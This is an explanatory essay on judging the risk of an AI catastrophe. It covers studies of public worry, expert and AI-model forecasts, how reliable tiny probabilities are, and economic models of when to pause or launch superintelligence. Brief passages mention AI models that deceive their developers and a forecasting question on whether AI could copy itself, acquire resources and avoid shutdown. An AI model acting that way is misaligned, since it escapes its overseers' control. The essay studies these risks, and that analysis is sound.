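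People may also feel little worry because they avoid the subject. Gowers wondered whether, if he believed that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. He found it easier not to form the belief. Years earlier, he had avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after being told that nobody could read it and not become a vegetarian. He resisted *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, for the same reason. When someone gave him a copy in the autumn of 2026, he finished it within a day and thought it better than he had expected. He admits that until recently his arguments against extinction risk were the first ones that occur to people, and that others already had answers to them.

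Gowers is probably not unusual. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) say that warnings of extinction did not mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They report that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. A person who feels calm about AI may have judged the risk to be small, or may never have thought about it.

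### Whether one fear drives out another

Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction assume that it reduces concern about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons between February and June 2024. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single newspaper style so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

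The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 points in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| What people rated about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
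| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

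The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, and the adjustment allows for the number of hypotheses tested. Only the 0.18-point rise is clearly more than chance, and it goes against the distraction theory. The 0.42-point fall supports the theory, but it narrowly misses the usual cut-off of 0.05 and didn't recur in the larger third study. Immediate harms remained people's main concern after they read about extinction.

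This is good evidence about individuals, at least after a single reading of five headlines, but it is weaker evidence about institutions, because a survey respondent can rate every danger highly while a legislature has to divide its time among bills. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions several ways this might happen. For example, some critics blame talk of extinction for drawing investment into AI, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT drew the investment, which then led to more talk of extinction. The paper accepts that such talk could distract if it were very abstract, concerned only future systems and explicitly played down current harms.

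Covid-19 provided a larger test of whether people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new fear displaces old ones. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was as serious as before. Their average rating on the fourth, its seriousness for their own families, fell by just 0.1 points out of five. Yet the share of British tweets mentioning "climate" fell by 56%, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic took hold to 0.064% in the months after.

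*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in the United States, Italy and China. As people's worry about Covid-19 and attention to it grew, their attention to climate change fell but their worry about it didn't. But *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025), a review, cites studies in which worry about the climate did fall during the pandemic and during wars. Concern can also spread from one cause to another. Gowers cut down on meat for the sake of the climate and then found himself caring more about animals.

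Attention, then, seems more limited than worry, and losing it can matter. Researchers at the University of Colorado found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even momentarily, made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing (CU Boulder, *Waning attention climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects*, 2020). The complaint about distraction is therefore most plausible for front pages, parliamentary time and regulators' working hours.

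### What the next dollar would achieve

Price asks why people shouldn't care about both the short-term and the long-term risks of AI, and about the connections between them. They can, but someone still has to divide the budget. The next dollar should go where it prevents the most harm, and a danger's likelihood and expected loss aren't enough to determine where that is. The dollar may prevent more harm if it's spent on a less likely danger that few people are working on, because the cheapest precautions against it are still available.

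Suppose that over the next decade floods will kill a million people on average, and governments will spend $10 billion on preventing them. Suppose also that engineered pathogens will kill 200,000 people on average, and governments will spend $100 million on preventing that. If spending 1% more on either threat cuts its death toll by 0.01%, an extra $1 million prevents one death if spent on floods and 20 if spent on pathogens.

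People may neglect a danger because nothing they could do would help, so neglect alone isn't enough reason to give it priority. The advantage of working on a neglected danger also shrinks as funding grows, so the argument for AI safety depends on how much people already spend on it. The same reasoning supports resilience, which governments have also neglected.

### Priorities under a 2% chance

For the test case, it makes sense to start with measures that would be worth having even if the forecast were wrong. Suppose half of the 2% chance comes from attacks that people carry out with AI, and that DNA screening, better-defended networks and early warning would prevent a fifth of those catastrophes. The total chance would fall to 1.8%, and expected deaths would fall by at least 1.6 million. The same measures would also stop many smaller attacks, so someone who considers an AI catastrophe a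 fantasy could still support them.

None of this justifies dropping research on how to keep control of AI systems. That research competes only slightly with work on present harms, because the people who can test whether a model deceives its developers are mostly not those who would enforce laws against discrimination or help workers who lose their jobs.

The real conflict is over open models. Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously promote them for now, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. But nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, so a change of course would affect only later models. A government that accepted the 2% forecast would have good reason to delay the open release of the most capable models until defences were ready, even if the delay reduced competition somewhat.

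## How far the stated probabilities can be trusted

People need some reason to believe a 2% forecast before they delay open models because of it, multiply it by a death toll or compare it with a regulator's limit. Many critics reject the results of such calculations without disputing the steps, because they think the starting probability is a guess. If they are right, nobody can work out how much concern is due by using a standard that requires a probability.

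### Two forecasts from 2026

The 2% comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey of AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered the second wave in August and September 2025. They were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

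*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that panellists spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. The ninth survey, which produced the 2% estimate, also covered cybercrime, the decline of democracies and government restrictions on AI, often under several scenarios. Few panellists can have spent long on the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity.

In September 2026 the institute launched a second forecast, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which uses AI models instead of human forecasters. It takes the four models that score highest on an index of AI capabilities, with no more than one from each family, and publishes the median of their answers. Every week each model searches the web and gives its probabilities with a short explanation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The first four were GPT-6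 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, all made by OpenAI or Anthropic.

| Chance of an AI catastrophe killing 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO's models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

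The models' figure is fairly close to the experts' for 2030 but three times as high for 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the models' answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), or from 12 million to 60 million expected deaths at the minimum toll. The figures change weekly, which may be why Harford gives the models' 2050 figure as less than 5%. AIRO isn't an independent check on LEAP, because its models have access to the panel's published results.

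Some of the uncertainty is about when to attribute a catastrophe to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that some experts, in their written reasons, thought AI was becoming so involved in every danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while others considered the other main causes separate from AI. Panellists might therefore disagree about whether to count a war fought partly with AI-guided weapons.

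### What persuasion changed

The institute had earlier tested whether argument would bring forecasters closer to agreement. From June to October 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They estimated the chances of disasters from nuclear weapons, disease and AI, and could earn bonuses for persuading one another.

The median expert gave a 20% chance that some catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups differed most on AI. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, the event in the test case, the AI experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 0.73%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* says few minds changed, even among the most active participants.

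In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who were worried about AI read and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median worried expert 31.

The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried experts' median fell from 25% to 20%. The experts' median was therefore still about 170 times the sceptics', down from 250 times, and many participants didn't attribute even that change to the arguments.

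Each group could summarise the other's case well, so their disagreement didn't come from misunderstanding. Both also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking. But the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping events was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, not far below the worried group's 40%.

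The participants also looked for events before 2030 that might settle the argument. One of the best candidates was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. By their own estimates, learning the answer would close only about a twentieth of the gap on average. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says the sceptics thought such a finding just 1% likely, but that it would have raised their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%.

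These results suggest that the probability a person gives for AI catastrophe depends largely on their general picture of how the world works. That picture may be right, but a panel's median then depends heavily on whom the organisers invite. In 2022, a panel of only superforecasters would have given a probability for 2050 about a seventh as high as the AI experts did.

### The record so far

Forecasters' predictions about AI itself are easier to check, and they have mostly been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Across the olympiad and three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave the actual results an average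 probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

Both groups expected that by 2024 machines would be capturing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually were, so the forecasters weren't too cautious about technology in general.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the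 efficacy of safeguards*, biosecurity experts expected AI to match leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting after 2030, but it had already done so by 2025.

Forecasters can underestimate what AI can do without underestimating the harm it will cause. Todd notes that most were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. But LEAP's experts think rapid progress makes a catastrophe more likely, so a reader who believes they still underestimate the pace should move from their 2% estimate towards the 5% they give for rapid progress.

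Tournament participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk, so it is little help in choosing between the optimists and the pessimists.

AI forecasters have a good record on short-range questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The questions come from prediction markets and regularly updated data, such as economic statistics. One system ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

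The comparison has weaknesses. The superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, though Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Dominus's *The copier line* (2026) points out that forecasters see the market's price before they answer the market questions. By August, ForecastBench had tested 527 human and AI forecasters, and none had reliably beaten that price.

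Success on short-range questions also doesn't show that a model can predict a catastrophe decades away. Alexander reports that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The institute is still measuring how much they have improved. Parity with superforecasters is a good reason to take AIRO as seriously as a panel of skilled people, but skilled people also disagree widely about AI catastrophe.

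### How the question changes the answer

The way a survey asks for a very small probability can affect the answer more than what respondents know. In 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about the chance of extinction, those who answered in odds ("1 in so many") gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. Readers of the institute's announcement suggested that percentages draw people towards numbers between 1 and 99, whereas odds remind them of lotteries. Another reader suspected that the examples of rare events shown with the question had more effect than the format.

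If the experts' 2% were a million times too high, the minimum expected toll would be 16 deaths instead of 16 million, which is hard to believe. An employee of the institute replied that the format probably affected experts and superforecasters less, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But the employee added that researchers have hardly studied how people forecast low probabilities, and Karger concedes that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

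LEAP's forecasts also seem imprecise. The medians for 2050 and 2100 are all 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%, the round numbers that people choose when they have only a rough idea. A panellist who answers 2% may not be able to rule out 1% or 5%.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Distrust of a probability can also be a reason for more concern. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The argument may contain a mistake, and then the chance could be much higher. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

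P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument behind the report's figure of one in a billion has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the disaster has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The chance that the argument is sound and the disaster happens is then just under one in a billion, but the chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

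A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be generous. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would end in retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers never reach that point. They distinguish three places where a mistake can enter:

- The calculation can be wrong. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric.
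- The model can leave something out. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb understood the physics but misjudged lithium's part in the explosion, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
- The theory can be incomplete. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it.

Particle colliders provide the best-known test of the argument. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people feared it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the planet into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars. An influential 1999 paper used this reasoning to put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

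That paper's argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the paper's estimate of the risk. The safety case did turn out to be flawed, because it relied on the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe. People can only ever observe a planet that has survived, however rare survival may be. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published a correction, which put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year.

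Physicists have stated even smaller probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. No one can be that confident of having made no mistake. Ord and colleagues calculate that even if the collider's safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to keep expected deaths below 1,000. They saw no good argument for a figure that low.

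They do praise the study's method. Mangano and Steven Giddings argued first that any tiny black holes would evaporate, then that black holes which didn't evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, and finally that dangerous ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A mistake in one argument doesn't invalidate the others. AI developers could strengthen their safety cases in the same way.

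The formula changes a moderate probability much less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the reasoning behind the 2% forecast is worthless. The total falls to 1.8% if the true chance of catastrophe in that case is zero, and rises to 2.8% if it is 10%.

The formula matters more for people who are confident that AI is safe. Someone might be 99% sure that a catastrophe by 2050 is impossible, but put the chance at 10% if they are wrong. That person should still give it a 0.1% chance, which means at least 800,000 expected deaths. To get the chance down to one in a million, they would have to be 99.999% sure.

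Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't require people to worry about everything, such as the chance that dropping a pencil destroys the world. They say nobody has a plausible account of how a pencil could do that, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel out. Researchers have, however, described several ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe.

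### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government couldn't justify these probabilities to its citizens. Insurers can predict car accidents from past accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the frequency of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Estimates of the risk from AI therefore rest on personal judgement. They accept that people may rely on their own judgement in private decisions, but argue that a state needs better reasons to restrict its citizens' freedom.

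They also doubt that a good track record could show whose judgement to trust. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never states a probability below 1%. Proving from their scores that this forecaster was worse would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

Those numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer separate sets of questions, most of them about events that aren't rare. Asking only about rare events would test forecasts faster. If someone gave a 2% chance to each of 150 unrelated disasters and none of them happened, we would have good reason to suspect exaggeration, since accurate forecasts would produce that result only about 5% of the time. AIRO also predicts smaller disasters, and Harford thinks we may learn something about the larger ones from their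 outcomes.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the estimates are too high because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, arguing that those who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. That rule is defensible for legislation, but it doesn't help find the most accurate probability.

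Hubinger's post in September 2026 prompted more criticism. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that combining many baseless numbers produces one baseless number. This argument is only partly right, because combining forecasts cancels individual errors, though not the errors that everyone shares. On the questions that the institute could check, the median of the tournament's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's. Benthall objects that "AI" is too vague a term for the hazard, and asks which outcomes are supposed to be as bad as extinction. LEAP's definition specifies the outcome by counting deaths, but it does little to make the hazard less vague.

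Other critics object to stating the numbers in public. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, urges AI companies' employees to explain the dangers without percentages, because they imply expertise and evidence that nobody has. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, is more sympathetic to the employees but sees the same problem. Patients assume that a surgeon's odds for an operation come from an established procedure, and a client would be angry to learn that a financial adviser's stated 0.05% chance of ruin was a guess.

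Gold and Valentine are right about how forecasts should be presented. A forecaster who says "my guess is 10%, and I could easily be wrong by a factor of five" misleads fewer people than one who says "10%". But it doesn't follow that governments should ignore the guess.

### The number nobody states

Karger replies to such critics that people who make decisions about complex subjects already rely on forecasts, whether or not they state them. A legislator who holds a hearing on AI catastrophe has assumed that the risk is large enough to justify one. Stating the probability lets others challenge it.

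*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, examines the imprecise language Narayanan and Kapoor use about AI risk. They call for policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", a word that readers will interpret differently. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which leaves open by how much.

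The same essay gives an example of how numerical forecasts can help before an unusual event. In the winter of 2021–22, commentators disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. AI catastrophe, unlike war, has no precedents, so the example shows only that a rough number can be more useful than conflicting opinions.

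A decision can imply an estimate of probability. Suppose a $10 billion programme would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, whatever that risk is. If an American life is valued at $10 million and the catastrophe causes the minimum death toll, the programme is worth its cost when the chance of catastrophe is above about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,300. A government that rejects the programme because the probability is unknowable is acting as though the chance were lower than that. It might instead doubt that the programme would work, but that is also a judgement about probability.

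Narayanan and Kapoor can avoid this problem for measures such as DNA screening, which would be worth having for other reasons, but not when they reject limits on AI development. The evidence that limits would increase the risk is no better than the evidence for the forecasts they criticise. One reader of their essay asked whether good policies shouldn't also work if the risk is high.

### What survives a large error

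Informed groups have given probabilities that differ by a factor of ten or more, so the 2% could be badly wrong. The table shows how much would change if it were, using the same assumptions as before about the death toll and the value of a life.

| Chance of catastrophe by 2050 | Expected deaths, at least | Worth to Americans of removing a tenth of the risk | Average person's yearly risk, at least (UK limit: 1 in 10,000) | Yearly chance of catastrophe (UK limit for 50 deaths: 1 in 5,000) |
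|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 160,000 | $6.6 billion | 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 120,000 |
| 0.2% | 1.6 million | $66 billion | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 2% | 16 million | $660 billion | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 20% | 160 million | $6.6 trillion | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 120 |

Tolerability limits are the standard here most sensitive to errors in the stated probabilities. AI meets both British limits if the true chance is 0.2% and neither if it is 20%. Only a much stricter limit, such as Russell's 1 in 100 million a year, gives the same result in every row.

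Expected-loss reasoning works well for cheap measures but badly for expensive ones. The $10 billion programme is worth its cost in every row except the first. A $500 billion programme that achieved the same reduction would be worthwhile at 2% but would waste a great deal of money at 0.2%.

The case for ignoring the risk altogether is weak, since even the lowest estimate in the table, 0.02%, is twice Buffon's cut-off. The case for placing the burden of proof on developers holds across the table, because it requires the danger to be realistic but doesn't depend on its exact probability. Rules that use a range of probabilities are less secure, because their results depend on which estimates people accept as the ends of the range.

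Errors in the forecast matter less for duties to the people at risk. A company that endangers people without their consent must justify it whether the risk is 0.2% or 20%, though a smaller risk is easier to justify. An executive who sincerely believes the chance of extinction is 10% and goes ahead can't escape a charge of recklessness by pointing out that other forecasters say 2%.

Measures that also prevent more likely harms are the safest choice for anyone who distrusts all the forecasts. A long halt to AI development is at the other extreme, because it would be expensive whatever the true probability and is far easier to justify at 20% than at 0.02%.

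## What caution would cost and what is at stake

A long halt to AI development would do harm mainly by delaying AI's benefits. If advanced AI would cure diseases and make people much richer, each year of delay would mean more deaths and lower incomes, and a 2% chance of catastrophe might be worth accepting to have it sooner. The same risk would be far too high if AI brought little more than better software. The judgment also depends on whether the possible loss includes only people now alive or also everyone who might live after them.

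### The Faust parameter

Aaronson wrote *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023, while working on safety at OpenAI. *Should GPT exist?* defines a person's Faust parameter as the highest chance of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as what came before the Big Bang and how gravity fits with quantum theory. Aaronson's own figure "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

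The original bargain was for knowledge alone. Häggström counts all the benefits of continued AI development, including the hope that AI will protect humanity from other dangers. He gives no figure of his own, but says it is far below the present risk, which he thinks is in double digits. Someone who would accept 2% for knowledge should presumably accept more for knowledge and a cure for cancer. (The figure has to cover AI development as a whole, not each release.)

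Some readers mistook the 0.02 for a forecast. In reply, Aaronson's *Why am I not terrified of AI?* gave a separate estimate of about 2% for the chance that the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead with extreme caution. The 2% in the test case has a third meaning, because it also covers disasters that most people survive.

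Aaronson's main example of harmful caution is nuclear power. Activists in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were protecting the world from meltdowns and radioactive waste. Aaronson argues that they made nuclear power slow and expensive to build, which increased the world's dependence on fossil fuels and worsened climate change. The example shows that stopping a technology can do harm. But no reactor accident could have ended humanity, so the activists' mistake is weak evidence about how much caution a risk of extinction deserves.

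### Growth against extinction

People can choose a Faust parameter by intuition. But two years before the paper on safety spending, Jones (2023) calculated one from standard economic assumptions in *The A.I. Dilemma*.

In the simpler of two models, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to run it. Another year of AI adds 10% to everyone's consumption from then on. It also brings a 1% chance of losing that whole future, and Jones values each year of life in it at about six times a year's consumption. The expected loss is therefore 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so AI should keep running. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when

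value of a year of life = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

which here means when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption instead of six. If the yearly risk is 2%, the right-hand side is only five, and society should never start.

How soon people reach ten depends on how quickly the satisfaction from extra consumption declines. If every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, they should run AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much satisfaction as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

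In the second model, the risk of extinction arises only once, at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes unlimited at once, and mortality either stays the same or halves. The table gives the highest risk of extinction at which AI is still worth having.

| Satisfaction from each doubling of consumption | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, mortality halved |
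|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the same as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Half the last | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In the lower two rows, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because satisfaction has a ceiling and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. Lower mortality makes a much bigger difference because it adds years of life, which are also what extinction takes away, so it doesn't lose its value as people get richer.

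A rough calculation shows where the figures above 25% come from. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year. If people also have a 1% chance of dying each year, a person's future is worth 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 years. Halving that chance raises this to 1 ÷ 0.015, or about 67 years. A three-in-four chance of 67 years is worth about 50 years, so people should accept a 25% risk of immediate death for the medical benefits alone.

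At the minimum death toll, the test case's 0.2% risk per person is within the limit in every cell of the table. If the catastrophe kills everyone, the risk is 2%, which exceeds the limit only where the limit is 1.9%. Hubinger's 10% exceeds the limit wherever mortality stays the same and each doubling adds less satisfaction than the last. Someone who accepts a 10% risk on these grounds is therefore relying on medical progress, rather than greater wealth, to justify it.

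Jones points out two weaknesses in the model. It treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, because each person's risk is the same in both cases, though many people feel that extinction is worse. It also leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who spent much of his career warning about existential risk, surprised many readers by arguing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people now alive could rationally accept a very high chance of extinction. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves radically.

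The simplest comparison is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Healthy people in their early twenties have roughly a 0.07% chance of dying in any year, and someone who kept that chance forever would live about another 1,400 years on average. If a successful superintelligence gave everyone such health, and a failed one killed everyone at once, launching it would increase life expectancy whenever

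(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

Almost all of this result comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It would be 67% if those 60 years were also twice as good.

The break-even risk also falls if people care less about the distant future. When they discount each later year by 3%, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today and 40 years are worth about 18, so the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%. A second adjustment reflects that ten more years mean more to someone who would otherwise live 30 than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. Few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Using a typical estimate from health economics, Bostrom values a life in proportion to its length raised to the power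 of 0.74. A life of 1,400 years is then worth about 14 times as much as one of 40, rather than 35 times. This adjustment alone lowers the break-even risk from 97% to 93%, and combining it with discounting lowers the risk to 35%.

### What waiting would buy

"Now or never" is an artificial choice, because a launch could wait while researchers made the system safer. Bostrom's next model lets the risk fall by a fixed percentage each year, while people continue to die of other causes. Launching immediately is best only if

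risk < (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the limit is about 19%. So a 50% risk, which is far below the break-even point in the simple comparison, calls for a wait of about nine years, until it has fallen to 19%. With 3% discounting the wait is about 11 years.

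Waits are short if safety improves very quickly, because the risk soon becomes small, or if it hardly improves, because waiting barely reduces the risk. A 2% risk never justifies waiting a full year in this model, since 2.5% of people would die in the meantime.

But that 2.5% is much too high for a short delay. A constant yearly death rate of 1 in 40 gives an average of 40 more years of life, but most real deaths come late in life. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the population. Using the real death rate in the formula lowers the limit for immediate launch from 19% to about 6%. At a 2% risk, waiting is then worthwhile if safety work removes more than about 29% of the risk per year, compared with about 70% using Bostrom's death rate.

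Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest once developers have a system capable of superintelligence and can study it directly. In most versions of a more detailed model, the best plan then includes a pause of a few months or years before full deployment, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If tests can show how dangerous a system is, developers should launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones, rather than on a fixed date.

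The best launch date also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait for a successful one, so giving their interests extra weight favours launching earlier. A badly designed pause could also make matters worse, for example by moving AI development into secret military programmes or by becoming a permanent ban.

All of Bostrom's calculations count only people now alive, and he doesn't present a 97% risk as acceptable overall. He leaves future generations for later work and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

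### Objections to the life-expectancy calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that these limits too conveniently allow Bostrom to publish a reckless conclusion and then disown it as the mere result of a calculation. The complaint is partly unfair, because Bostrom states in his subtitle that the paper concerns existing people. But the comparison with surgery is misleading even to a reader who has noticed this, because a patient who dies in an operation usually leaves a family behind, and many patients take comfort in that.

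Häggström's stronger objection is that the calculation measures people's years of life and ignores most of what they want. People also want their children to outlive them, and many want humanity to continue. Suppose people were asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks most would find the question crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. This is a guess, and nobody seems to have run the survey. If he is right, launching at such odds for people's own good would be an extreme form of paternalism, and Häggström would first require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

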